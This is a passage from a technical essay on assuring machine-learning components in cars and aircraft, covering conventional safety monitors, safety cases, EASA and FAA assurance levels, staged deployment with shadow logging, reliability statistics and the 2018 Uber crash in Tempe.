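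*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes an intervention on weak evidence. A detector flagged an unfamiliar input although the car's speed and distance were normal. A probabilistic model then put the probability of the state that calls for fallback at 54%, and the car switched to adaptive cruise control. If that probability is accurate, nearly half of such interventions would be unnecessary. That rate may be acceptable for a mild fallback, but hardly for an emergency stop on a motorway.

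False alarms that trigger an intervention can also require stronger evidence than missed hazards, because a missed hazard causes harm only if the main channel has already failed, whereas a false alarm can cause harm without any other failure. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is acceptable for missed hazards. For false alarms with serious consequences, they suggest that the chance may have to be as low as 1 in a million. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 is enough.

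Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents that illustrate opposite errors. In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost engine power over Europe because the tanks feeding some of its engines had run empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in control was sending the right pumping commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, and suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have given an early warning with few false alarms.

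In 1997, an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 went through a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The roll rates were real, and the reset blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so proving its software correct would not have prevented this. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, because faulty data was hard to distinguish from violent motion and a false alarm was very dangerous.

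### Building the assurance argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains a common notation for safety cases. The argument starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The notation also records the assumptions and context on which the argument depends.

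For a learned component under a conventional channel, the main claim might be that the car avoids every stationary obstacle above a certain height, whatever the learned component does. It depends on five smaller claims:

| Claim | What must be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The check is sufficient | Anything that passes the check is safe in the real world | Hazard analysis, a proof from the checked property to the safety requirement, measurements of how well the sensors reflect that property |
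| The check is correct | The software carries out the check without faults | Formal proof, review, tests without a failure |
| The check is timely | The conventional channel always acts before the system leaves the safe set | Worst-case analysis of sensing, computing and actuation |
| The check is isolated | The learned component can't block, delay or alter it | Analysis of shared memory, processors, power and signals, and tests with deliberate faults |
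| The fallback is safe | The safe action works from every state in which it may be needed | Proof of the safe set, trials on the real machine, regular tests of the brakes or other equipment |

All five claims must hold, so the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the doubts about each. With a 1% doubt about sufficiency and a 0.1% doubt about each of the others, that sum is 1.4%. It can serve as p_B in the possibly-perfect bound, as long as the claims concern permanent properties of the design. Cutting the doubt about the proof of correctness to a tenth would lower the sum only to 1.31%, while halving the doubt about sufficiency would lower it to 0.9%.

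Both Airbus incidents involved insufficient checks. Littlewood and Rushby advise taking the monitored properties from the safety case of the whole system. The monitored component's requirements are a poor source because they may contain the mistake that the monitor should catch, and critical software usually meets its requirements anyway. They recommend either proving the monitor's code correct or generating it automatically from a formal statement of the property.

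The A340 also lacked isolation, because the alarm took effect only if the computers it was meant to check had failed. A similar weakness can arise if the backup takes over only when the main component reports its own failure. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that systems with machine learning can diagnose themselves well enough for this. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, warn that combining functions on one chip can make common causes of failure harder to find, although different kinds of processor on the same chip may help reveal design errors.

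In their safety theorem for Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues assume that the verification is sound, that a safe action is always available and that the conventional channel operates within its stated conditions. The theorem includes no deadline for the learned planner's second attempt and no proof that the two layers are isolated, so engineers who use it must establish both separately.

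A fallback that the system rarely uses may have broken long before anyone needs it. Suppose a brake actuator fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and only a test reveals the failure. With a test every 1,000 hours, a failure stays hidden for 500 hours on average, so the fallback is unavailable about 0.5% of the time. Testing every 10 hours reduces this to 0.005%. If the learned component fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, independently of the actuator, hidden actuator failures lead to 5 joint failures per million demands with the longer interval and 0.05 with the shorter one.

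The learned component needs its own evidence whenever the argument uses a value for p_A. Paterson and colleagues organise this evidence in six stages: defining the component's role, setting its requirements, managing the data, training, verification, and deployment. The target may now be 1 failure in 1,000 demands, which is feasible to test. But if a new city or a different camera made the learned component fail ten times as often, p_A × p_B would also be ten times as high, even with no change in the conventional channel.

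## What regulators and standards accept

Aviation authorities check whether each component has the assurance level its job requires before they consider a probability such as p_A × p_B. EASA currently accepts learned components only up to level C, while a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft needs level A. A neural network can therefore be part of such a function only if a conventional channel beside it lowers the level the network needs.

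### How a component gets its level

Developers begin with a functional hazard assessment. As The Air Current defines it, this identifies every function on board and the consequences of losing it or having it malfunction. Each harmful outcome is a *failure condition*, and its severity determines both the assurance level and how often the condition may occur. For large aeroplanes, the usual scale is:

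| Severity | Typical effect | Level | Permitted average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | A | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | D | 1 in 1,000 |
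| None | No effect on safety | E | No limit |

The last two columns deal with different causes of failure. Hardware breaks at rates that engineers can measure and compare with the permitted frequency. Software does not wear out, so it fails only because of errors made in development. EASA notes in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, that the usual methods do not assign a failure rate to software. They rely on rigorous development to make errors unlikely enough.

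EASA wants developers of learned components to choose performance measures that give an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment. A team that trains a level C network therefore has to show that it worked rigorously and measure how often the network fails, while a team that writes conventional level C software only has to show that it worked rigorously.

If an error in one component is enough to cause the failure condition, that component needs the full level. If the condition requires errors in two independent components, the industry guideline ARP4754 lets developers reduce the level of one or both. For a catastrophic condition they can choose between two combinations:

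- one component at level A and the other at level C or above;
- both components at level B.

This reduction is called *architectural credit*. The first combination is the typical one that Fenn and colleagues described, with a simple monitor at level A and the complex function it monitors at level C. In either combination, each component must still have the level that matches the worst effect it can cause by itself while the other works correctly.

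Credit also depends on independence, which separate development alone does not ensure. A monitor with its own requirements, such as "never leave this corridor", is less likely to share a mistake with the network than a second program written to do the same task.

### Allocating levels for an automatic landing

Suppose a neural network guides an aircraft to the runway using a camera, and wrong guidance close to the ground could cause a crash. That failure condition is catastrophic, so a network working alone would need level A.

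The engineers now add a conventional channel. It calculates the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. If the aircraft leaves a fixed corridor, the channel takes control and flies a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries the landing again. Wrong guidance from the network can then cause a crash only if the conventional channel also fails. The engineers can choose level A for the conventional channel and level C for the network, or level B for both.

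They must next consider what the network could do while the conventional channel works perfectly. It could steer out of the corridor and cause an unnecessary go-around. If the safety assessment rates that as major, level C is enough. If some go-arounds would begin so low that they could seriously injure people in the cabin, the network alone could cause a hazardous condition and would need level B. If there is a height below which no go-around can succeed, the network alone could cause a crash there and would need level A again.

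| Design | Network | Conventional channel | Within EASA's limit for the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | A | None | No |
| Both channels at the same level | B | B | No |
| Stricter conventional channel, network alone can cause at most a major condition | C | A | Yes |
| Stricter conventional channel, network alone can cause a hazardous condition | B | A | No |
| Go-around impossible below some height | A | A | No |

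Only one of these designs is within the limit, and it requires a conventional channel that can recover the aircraft from anything the network might do. This requirement is another form of the safe set in the Simplex architecture. If the safe set ends at 60 metres above the ground, for example, the engineers could have the network hand over to the pilot before the aircraft descends that far.

Parts shared by both channels need their own assurance level. If both channels send their commands through one switch, an error in that switch could let wrong guidance through, so the switch needs level A. So does any software that prepares data for both channels. If that software contained a neural network, the design would be outside EASA's limit however good the monitor was. Bansal and colleagues prohibit such shared networks in Synergistic Simplex for essentially the same reason.

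The levels do not establish that a crash is rare enough. If the network gave dangerously wrong guidance once in 10,000 hours, the conventional channel could be allowed to leave no more than 1 in 100,000 of those errors uncorrected. Engineers would need separate evidence for that figure, and overlapping failures make that evidence hard to get.

### Where EASA allows credit and where it does not

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in level "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system". This rule seems to exclude this kind of design. Read broadly, it would mean that a network inside a level A landing function needs level A whatever surrounds it.

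EASA writes, more narrowly, that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". An *item* is a piece of software or hardware, and a constituent is the bounded unit that contains the learned model. The rule concerns how developers divide assurance levels among the items inside that unit. For allocating levels down to the constituent, EASA refers developers to the usual standards, including ARP4754. It also allows different constituents in one system to have different levels.

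EASA's rule therefore apparently still allows credit for a conventional channel outside the constituent, as in the landing example, but not for a check inside it. Suppose a constituent needs level C and contains a network and a conventional check on the network's output. The usual rules might allow level C for the check and level D for the network, but EASA's rule keeps both at level C.

The boundary matters even more for critical functions, because EASA says that it will initially accept only constituents that contain no level A or B items. A level A monitor therefore has to be outside the constituent, since putting it inside with the network would make an otherwise acceptable design unacceptable.

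This reading has two weaknesses. EASA allows the usual standards "with adaptation", so it could demand more when a network is involved. The concept paper is also explicitly not definitive guidance, so a developer would need EASA's agreement for the particular project. Still, the text supports credit for a separate conventional channel much better than a general ban.

EASA also expects some monitoring inside the constituent. Its requirements include monitoring whether inputs are within the operational design domain and detecting unfamiliar ones. Other objectives cover monitoring outputs and confidence. These monitors may make the network more dependable, but under EASA's rule they cannot justify a lower level for it.

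### What a conventional backup can compensate for

Meeting level C is itself difficult for a network. EASA calls the additional work *learning assurance*, and its objectives include:

- separate data for training, for tuning the model and for the final test;
- a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs;
- evidence that its outputs remain stable across the operational design domain;
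- evidence that it copes with adverse conditions;
- a further check after engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.

EASA expects that some developers will be unable to meet all objectives for learning assurance and explainability. It therefore describes *safety risk mitigation*, an additional layer of protection against the remaining risk. Its main example is to monitor the learned component's output in real time, disable the component when necessary and recover through a traditional backup system, as in the Simplex architecture, though EASA does not use that name.

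The conventional channel can thus reduce the level that the network needs, and it can also compensate for some of the evidence missing at that level. For example, a developer who can't calculate a convincing bound for new inputs might add a verified backup that takes over when the output becomes implausible. EASA does not let the backup compensate for gaps in information security, the ethics assessment or the safety assessment, so the developer still has to work out what happens when the network fails.

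EASA says that mitigation, such as a backup, should match the remaining risk, and that developers are more likely to need it when the function is critical or the system has more autonomy. EASA may also require the backup to be independent of the learned constituent. It gives no formula for how much missing evidence a backup can offset, so that is largely a matter for discussion between the developer and the authority.

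EASA is more lenient about tools used on the ground. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, argues that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An organisation that relies on the output for safety without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A learned program that proposes a maintenance schedule might therefore need no qualification if conventional software checks every safety requirement on the schedule. EASA applies this principle to tools that approved organisations use, so it does not directly exempt a network that runs in an aircraft.

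### EASA's AI levels describe the role of a person

EASA also sorts systems into AI levels, which are easy to confuse with assurance levels. An AI level describes how decisions are divided between the system and the person who uses it:

| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person to decide | Full |
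| 2A | Decides as directed and acts automatically | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts automatically, with a person who can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Not applicable |

The person can intervene in every action at level 2, but at level 3A can override the system only when safety or security requires it. EASA's example of level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

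The two scales are largely independent. EASA points out that even a level 1A system may be safety-critical, because wrong information can mislead a pilot. Conversely, a highly autonomous system could have a low assurance level if its failure would harm nobody.

EASA defines authority as the ability of the system or the person to make decisions without the other's approval, so the definition does not account for a conventional channel. A drone that flies unsupervised would be at AI level 3B, which the 2024 concept paper does not cover, even if a verified controller could refuse every command from its network. The same drone might qualify as level 2 if a remote pilot could monitor and override every action.

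For a design whose safety depends on a verified controller, the human's role seems a poor measure of how much power the learned component has. That role matters for training, displays and responsibility, but a tired supervisor may catch fewer errors than a conventional check. EASA recognised in its 2026 paper that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Developers therefore have to describe how authority is divided between the person and the system, and between the learned and conventional channels inside the system.

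An AI level also stays fixed in operation, so if a system only advises during landing but decides automatically during cruise, EASA gives it the higher level for the whole flight. The 2026 paper adds a level 0 for systems that process information without interacting with a user or contributing to decisions.

The 2024 guidance is also limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, with models that developers freeze before approval. It excludes reinforcement learning, so it does not cover most of the controllers that researchers have trained with safety filters, however sound the filters are. EASA's text explicitly includes unsupervised learning, although Bezzecchi and colleagues say the guidance covers only supervised learning.

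### The FAA works through individual projects

Unlike EASA, which wrote general objectives before approving its first applications, the FAA prefers to learn from specific ones. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA tells developers to use existing aviation requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk applications, and adjusting the assurance methods as experience grows.

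The FAA gains this experience through issue papers, like the one it agreed with Collins for the level D altitude function. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that experimental aircraft, uncrewed aircraft and cargo operations also offer experience at lower risk.

The FAA's principles, as the roadmap summarises them, set no fixed limit like EASA's ban on levels A and B. The FAA refers to existing industry standards for deciding how critical a subsystem or algorithm is and which assurance level it needs. Those standards include architectural credit, so a level C network under a level A monitor is conceivable in the United States too. But a developer has no written assurance that the FAA would accept it, and the Collins case is no precedent, because Collins did not use such a monitor to justify a lower level.

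The FAA calls this approach agile but writes that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. A company building a camera that finds runways cannot learn what it must prove from an issue paper written for another company's altitude function. A developer can at least read most of the questions in advance in EASA's concept paper, though some have no good answers yet.

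The FAA and EASA routes are more alike in practice than on paper. While EASA prepares its rules, it also handles early projects individually, using special conditions and certification review items, which are its counterparts to the FAA's issue papers. Both authorities want models to stay fixed after approval and begin with less critical functions.

EASA and the FAA describe the machine's role differently. EASA's example of a level 2B system is a "virtual co-pilot" that shares tasks and talks in ordinary language with the human pilot. The FAA writes that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a co-pilot, because a system cannot bear responsibility. When automation takes over a task from a person, the responsibility moves to the system's designer, who has to state clearly which duties remain with people.

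Under the FAA's approach, the designer is responsible if the network makes a bad proposal and the monitor approves it, because the designer chose the network, the monitor and the division of work between them. A sound conventional monitor lets the designer meet that responsibility without explaining every decision the network makes.

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that, with two routes, manufacturers that sell in both markets may have to certify the same system twice. They advise companies to build learned components in a modular way that can satisfy the stricter authority on each point. They also recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing safety agreement between the United States and the European Union. All three authors work for manufacturers, which have an interest in a single process, but duplicated work is still expensive.

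### A joint standard that is still a draft

Aviation authorities usually avoid such duplication by accepting the same industry standard. For machine learning, that standard is to be ARP6983, numbered ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee formed in 2019 by two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is preparing it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft.

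The first edition will cover only models that developers train offline by supervised learning and then leave unchanged. Developers still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if a learned item needs more than level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. The landing design with a level C network and a level A conventional channel might still fit, provided the engineers developed the conventional channel under the existing standards.

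Under the draft, the learned constituent can be either a container for several pieces of software and hardware or part of a single item that also contains conventional software. The second arrangement is convenient for a small network, such as one that suggests altitudes. Engineers would have to keep a network and its level A monitor in separate items, because a single item containing both would need to meet level A, which would put the network outside the standard's scope.

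For air traffic control systems, the draft standard covers assurance levels that EASA's 2024 paper excludes. These ground systems use different scales from aircraft, and a lower number is stricter. EASA's table places assurance level 3 and software assurance level 2 for ground systems in the same column as aircraft level C. The draft includes all three, but EASA accepts only aircraft level C. A developer could therefore follow the standard correctly and still have a ground system that EASA would not initially accept.

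According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more fundamental concern, that the draft concentrates on how developers work instead of on the network they produce. This matters because the same careful procedure can produce a good network from one dataset and a poor one from another. The FAA would rather see evidence of the trained model's properties, such as its expected error.

The committee describes its approach as performance-based, with requirements for the network's performance at the system level. It also regards a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These views are consistent only if "correct" means that the network meets a stated performance threshold. If the threshold allows one error in 1,000 runway detections, a network that makes errors at that rate is still correct. Even under the standard, engineers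 still have to design the rest of the system so that those errors are harmless.

Publication of ED-324 has fallen behind schedule. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation in August 2025, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft and gives 31 December 2026 as the target date.

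The accompanying documents are due later than the standard. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish worked examples in the second quarter of 2026. EUROCAE now aims to finish its use cases, supporting information and a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027. If the standard and these documents arrive on schedule, developers will have the standard for about six months before they can see how the committee would apply it.

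### EASA's proposals and the first approvals

EASA wanted ED-324 in time to support its own rules, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the timetable was the agency's main concern about the standard. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Even if ED-324 meets its new date, it will appear more than a year after the proposal it was meant to support.

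According to EASA, the proposal implements the requirements of the European Union's AI Act for certain areas of aviation and is meant to extend to others later. Halldale reports that the proposed requirements are general and do not depend on a particular technology. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would revisit its exclusion of levels A and B once it had gained experience with machine learning, so the new rules will probably not allow machine learning at those levels immediately.

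A notice of proposed amendment is a non-binding draft for public comment. Unmanned Airspace reports that this one is open for consultation for three months and describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The EASA document that defines the task lists many of the regulations concerned, including those on air crew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic.

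EASA's list of recent work for the Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026 includes the first proposal but not the second. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report on an EASA event that month, describes the agency as still working to apply the framework to individual areas. A delay into 2027 would not be surprising, because the second proposal has to turn general principles into requirements that inspectors can apply to particular equipment.

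On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit symbols and rules, and AI level 3. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. The extension could matter a great deal for designs in which a verified controller supervises a learned one, because many of them use reinforcement learning and some operate without a person. But EASA still described Issue 03 as proposed in September, and guidance on how to assess such a system does not permit its use at a higher assurance level.

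The first European approvals have also been slow to arrive. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected them by the end of that year. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first uses might be systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. EASA's list of September 2026 contains guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product. Until EASA or a manufacturer names a certified system, these approvals are best treated as expected rather than granted.

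Both functions are cautious choices. A runway overrun warning leaves the pilots to decide what to do. If traffic detection also only alerts the crew, neither approval would settle whether EASA accepts a level C network that flies the aircraft under a level A conventional channel. Settling that would take an application in which the network controls something whose failure could be catastrophic and the developer explicitly claims credit for the channel that can overrule it.

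## Widening the learned component's role in steps

Developers can rarely prove at the outset that a learned component deserves much authority. They can give it a small role and enlarge that role if the evidence collected there is good. The FAA wants to introduce AI into aviation in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how software engineers test a new controller offline and in simulators, run it beside the existing controller without letting it act, and then let it act in a small share of cases. They deploy it fully only after testing the monitoring and the *rollback* (the return to the previous version).

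### Five steps, each with a way back

In a machine with a conventional channel, the roles described in earlier sections can serve as the steps in between:

| Step | Evidence needed to enter | Measurements to keep | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Good offline tests, proof that the component can't affect the machine | Every output, with the inputs and conditions | Any effect on the live system, such as a delay |
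| Advice | Error rate in shadow operation, for each kind of situation | How often people accept advice, and how often they accept wrong advice | People accept more wrong advice than the safety case assumes |
| Requests for caution | False-alarm rate in shadow operation | Unnecessary stops, hazards that only this component caught | Too many unnecessary stops |
| Action under tight limits | Verified check and fallback, simulations in which the component acts, a failure rate low enough for the role | Rejected proposals, takeovers, near misses | More takeovers than predicted, or any hazard the check missed |
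| Action under wider limits | Failure rate while acting, safe set recalculated for the new limits | The same, for each new condition | The same, or an untested change of model or sensor |

A tight limit might be a low speed, a single route or a small range of corrections. Some projects can skip a step. For example, advice is useless for a brake controller that must react in a tenth of a second.

Before a step begins, engineers should set numerical conditions for reversing it. Suppose the safety case allows 1 rejected proposal in 10,000, and the engineers withdraw the component after four rejections within 10,000 proposals. A component that just meets the limit then has about a 2% chance of being withdrawn, while one with ten times the allowed rejection rate is caught 99% of the time. But the rule misses a component with twice the allowed rate 86% of the time, so detecting a slow decline requires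 a longer record. A single failure that gets past the check and endangers someone should be enough to withdraw the component.

### What engineers log in shadow operation

In *shadow operation*, the learned component runs on live inputs, but its outputs have no effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a suitable log, using the example of a monitor that either allows a planned path or intervenes. The log has one entry per decision, not one per camera image. Each entry contains the output, the software version, the synchronized inputs needed to judge the decision later, and tags for conditions such as rain or a speed band.

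Engineers also need a rule for judging what the right output would have been, set in advance and independent of the component's own score. For example, intervening is right if continuing would have brought the car within a set distance of an obstacle. When nothing interfered with the planned path, engineers can apply the rule to what happened next, which Salako and Muhammad call factual judgement.

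If the driver or the conventional channel braked, a safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary. To judge whether it was, the engineers must reconstruct from the log what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, and must also model how other road users would have reacted. This *counterfactual* judgement is only as good as the model behind it.

In one entry of an invented log in the paper, the car is 22.4 m from an object and approaching it at 7.3 m/s. The monitor intervenes, and the reconstruction shows that this was unnecessary. Two entries later, at 20.9 m and the same approach speed, the monitor allows the path when it should have intervened. The two situations differ by only about 0.2 seconds in time to contact, so a small error in the reconstruction could reverse a label.

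Engineers should review the entries where the channels disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. Otherwise they will miss errors that both channels make.

The log must distinguish false alarms from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that records only that a failure occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two misses. If only 500 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 1 in 250 of them, even though it missed only 1 in 25,000 decisions overall.

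### Why the results transfer only partly

A component in shadow operation does not affect the situations it encounters. If a network steers 1 cm too far left in every cycle, each log entry shows an error of 1 cm while a driver keeps the car centred. When the network steers the car, the errors can add up. After five seconds at ten cycles a second, the car may be 50 cm off centre, where the camera records views that never appeared in the log.

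The acting driver also affects which situations the log contains. If careful drivers slow down before a school, the log contains no case of arriving there too fast. Other people react to what the car does, so the log can't show how they would have reacted to commands that the component issued but the car didn't carry out. Engineers can let the component act in simulations that start from logged situations, but the simulated people may behave differently from real ones. A good shadow record is therefore a reason to try the component under tight limits, and only its record under those limits can justify widening them.

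Shadow operation finds problems that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to components of embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot. Of the harmful changes that either method detected, isolated tests found 60% and shadow operation found the other 40%. In each run, shadow operation found about 17 cases in which behaviour had drifted from the agent's policy and 8 of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing.

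### Averages that hide the worst conditions

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose estimating reliability separately for every combination of conditions, such as rain at night. They first simulated a shadow deployment of 5,000 cycles with known failure rates in eight situations. The estimates approached the true rates and stayed more uncertain for the rare situations.

They then analysed a real object detector on recorded road images, which engineers could do in the same way with a shadow log:

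| Conditions | People in the images | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The overall figure is almost useless for judging how well the detector works in fog. Twenty-two people is a small sample, but if the detector found 65% of people in fog and the detections were independent, it would find five or fewer of 22 less than once in 10,000 samples. Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting the detector's use in such conditions or first collecting more data in them.

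Restriction is often the only realistic choice. About one person in 1,100 in these images appears in fog at dawn or dusk. At that rate, engineers would have to record about 34 million people to get 30,000 in those conditions. The sorting also depends on correct tags. When the researchers deliberately filed clear-weather results under fog, the fog estimate quickly became too optimistic.

### The statistics of one promotion

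Suppose a component may act under tight limits if it fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, with 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, the engineers need about 30,000 representative demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need enough demands that a component exactly at the limit would have had at most one failure with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For p = 1/10,000, n is about 47,000. With two failures, n rises to about 63,000, so 50,000 demands with two failures would not be enough.

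Stopping at 30,000 if the record is clean and otherwise continuing to 47,000 gives a component at the limit two chances to pass. It passes the first test 5% of the time and the extended one another 2.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92%. Engineers who want 95% confidence should choose one of the two tests before they start.

The longer test is also less likely to reject a good component. A component that fails on 1 in 100,000 demands, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 demands without a failure and a 92% chance of getting through 47,000 with at most one.

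The demands must also be independent. A car that follows one cyclist for a minute at ten decisions a second logs 600 decisions about practically the same situation, so 30,000 decisions could come from only 50 cyclists. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops statistical methods for this problem. A simpler remedy is to count each encounter as one demand.

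### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

The calculation so far leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the results, but normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs, and finds the worst result consistent with them.

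Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the component fails on at most 1 in a million demands. The worst case puts the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, where a bad component is hardest to tell from a good one. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the component meets the limit is at least

0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) / (0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/10,000)).

This gives 95% confidence after about 7,500 demands, a quarter of the original number. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports the same saving for self-driving cars. By the classical method, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million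 miles are enough.

The saving depends entirely on the prior belief. If the engineers in the example started with 50% confidence instead of 90%, they would need about 29,700 demands, practically the same number as without any prior belief. Having 90% confidence in such a low failure rate would be hard to defend for a learned component alone. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore recommends pairing the learned system with conventionally verified safety subsystems, which justify a stronger prior belief about the whole vehicle.

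Bishop and colleagues also use the method to decide how fast a fleet may grow. They calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation for which the risk of an accident stays below a chosen limit. In a simple version, the assessor is 90% confident that the system will never cause an accident. Otherwise it causes one with an unknown probability q on each trip. After n trips without an accident, the probability of m more is

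(0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ).

For the worst value of q, the chance of an accident in the next n trips is at most 2.6%. If the accepted risk is 1%, the fleet can make about 0.29n more trips before the company must recalculate. After a safe year with 100 cars, those trips would take the same fleet three and a half months, but a fleet of 1,000 would make them in less than eleven days. A company that multiplies its fleet by ten after one good year is therefore taking a much larger risk than it might infer from its record.

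### What retraining does to the evidence

Retraining produces a different component, even if its name and purpose stay the same. The National Academies warn that small changes to the training data or the model can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. They also found little guidance on evaluating learned components already in operation.

Replacing the model does limited damage to evidence from shadow operation. Neither the old model nor the new one affected what happened, so engineers can run the new model on the old log and judge its outputs by the same rule. If it handles all 30,000 logged demands correctly, it meets the same statistical claim, provided nobody used the log to train or select it. Engineers can easily break that condition by testing several versions on the log and keeping one that passes. A version exactly at the failure-rate limit has a 5% chance of passing, but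 if ten such versions fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Engineers therefore need fresh data for the final test.

The log can't replace evidence from letting the new model drive, because the new model would have steered the car into different situations. Evidence about the monitor may not transfer to the new model either. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. If the old model's mistakes were mostly late braking and the new one's are mostly bad swerves, a monitor that caught 99% of the old mistakes may catch far fewer of the new ones. The proof that the conventional channel is safe regardless of the learned component's behavior remains valid as long as its assumptions still hold.

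Evidence gathered before a change can still support a safety claim after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much safe operation in the old conditions supports a claim about the new ones, if the assessor is 90% confident that the change made things no worse. In its example, 200 safe scenarios in the new conditions give 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from the old conditions raises this to only 89.9%, and more old evidence adds little. An assessor could treat a retrained model the same way, but would need evidence to justify 90% confidence that retraining made nothing worse.

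Frequent updates can therefore keep a developer from ever completing a test. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Waymo, the self-driving car company, had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. At that scale, a large fleet could drive 69 million miles, but not if a new version restarts the count every few months. It is usually better to collect improvements and release them together, keeping the model frozen between releases.

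### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 was allowed to act within wide limits, with a human operator as its main fallback. According to the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph.

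| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
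| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

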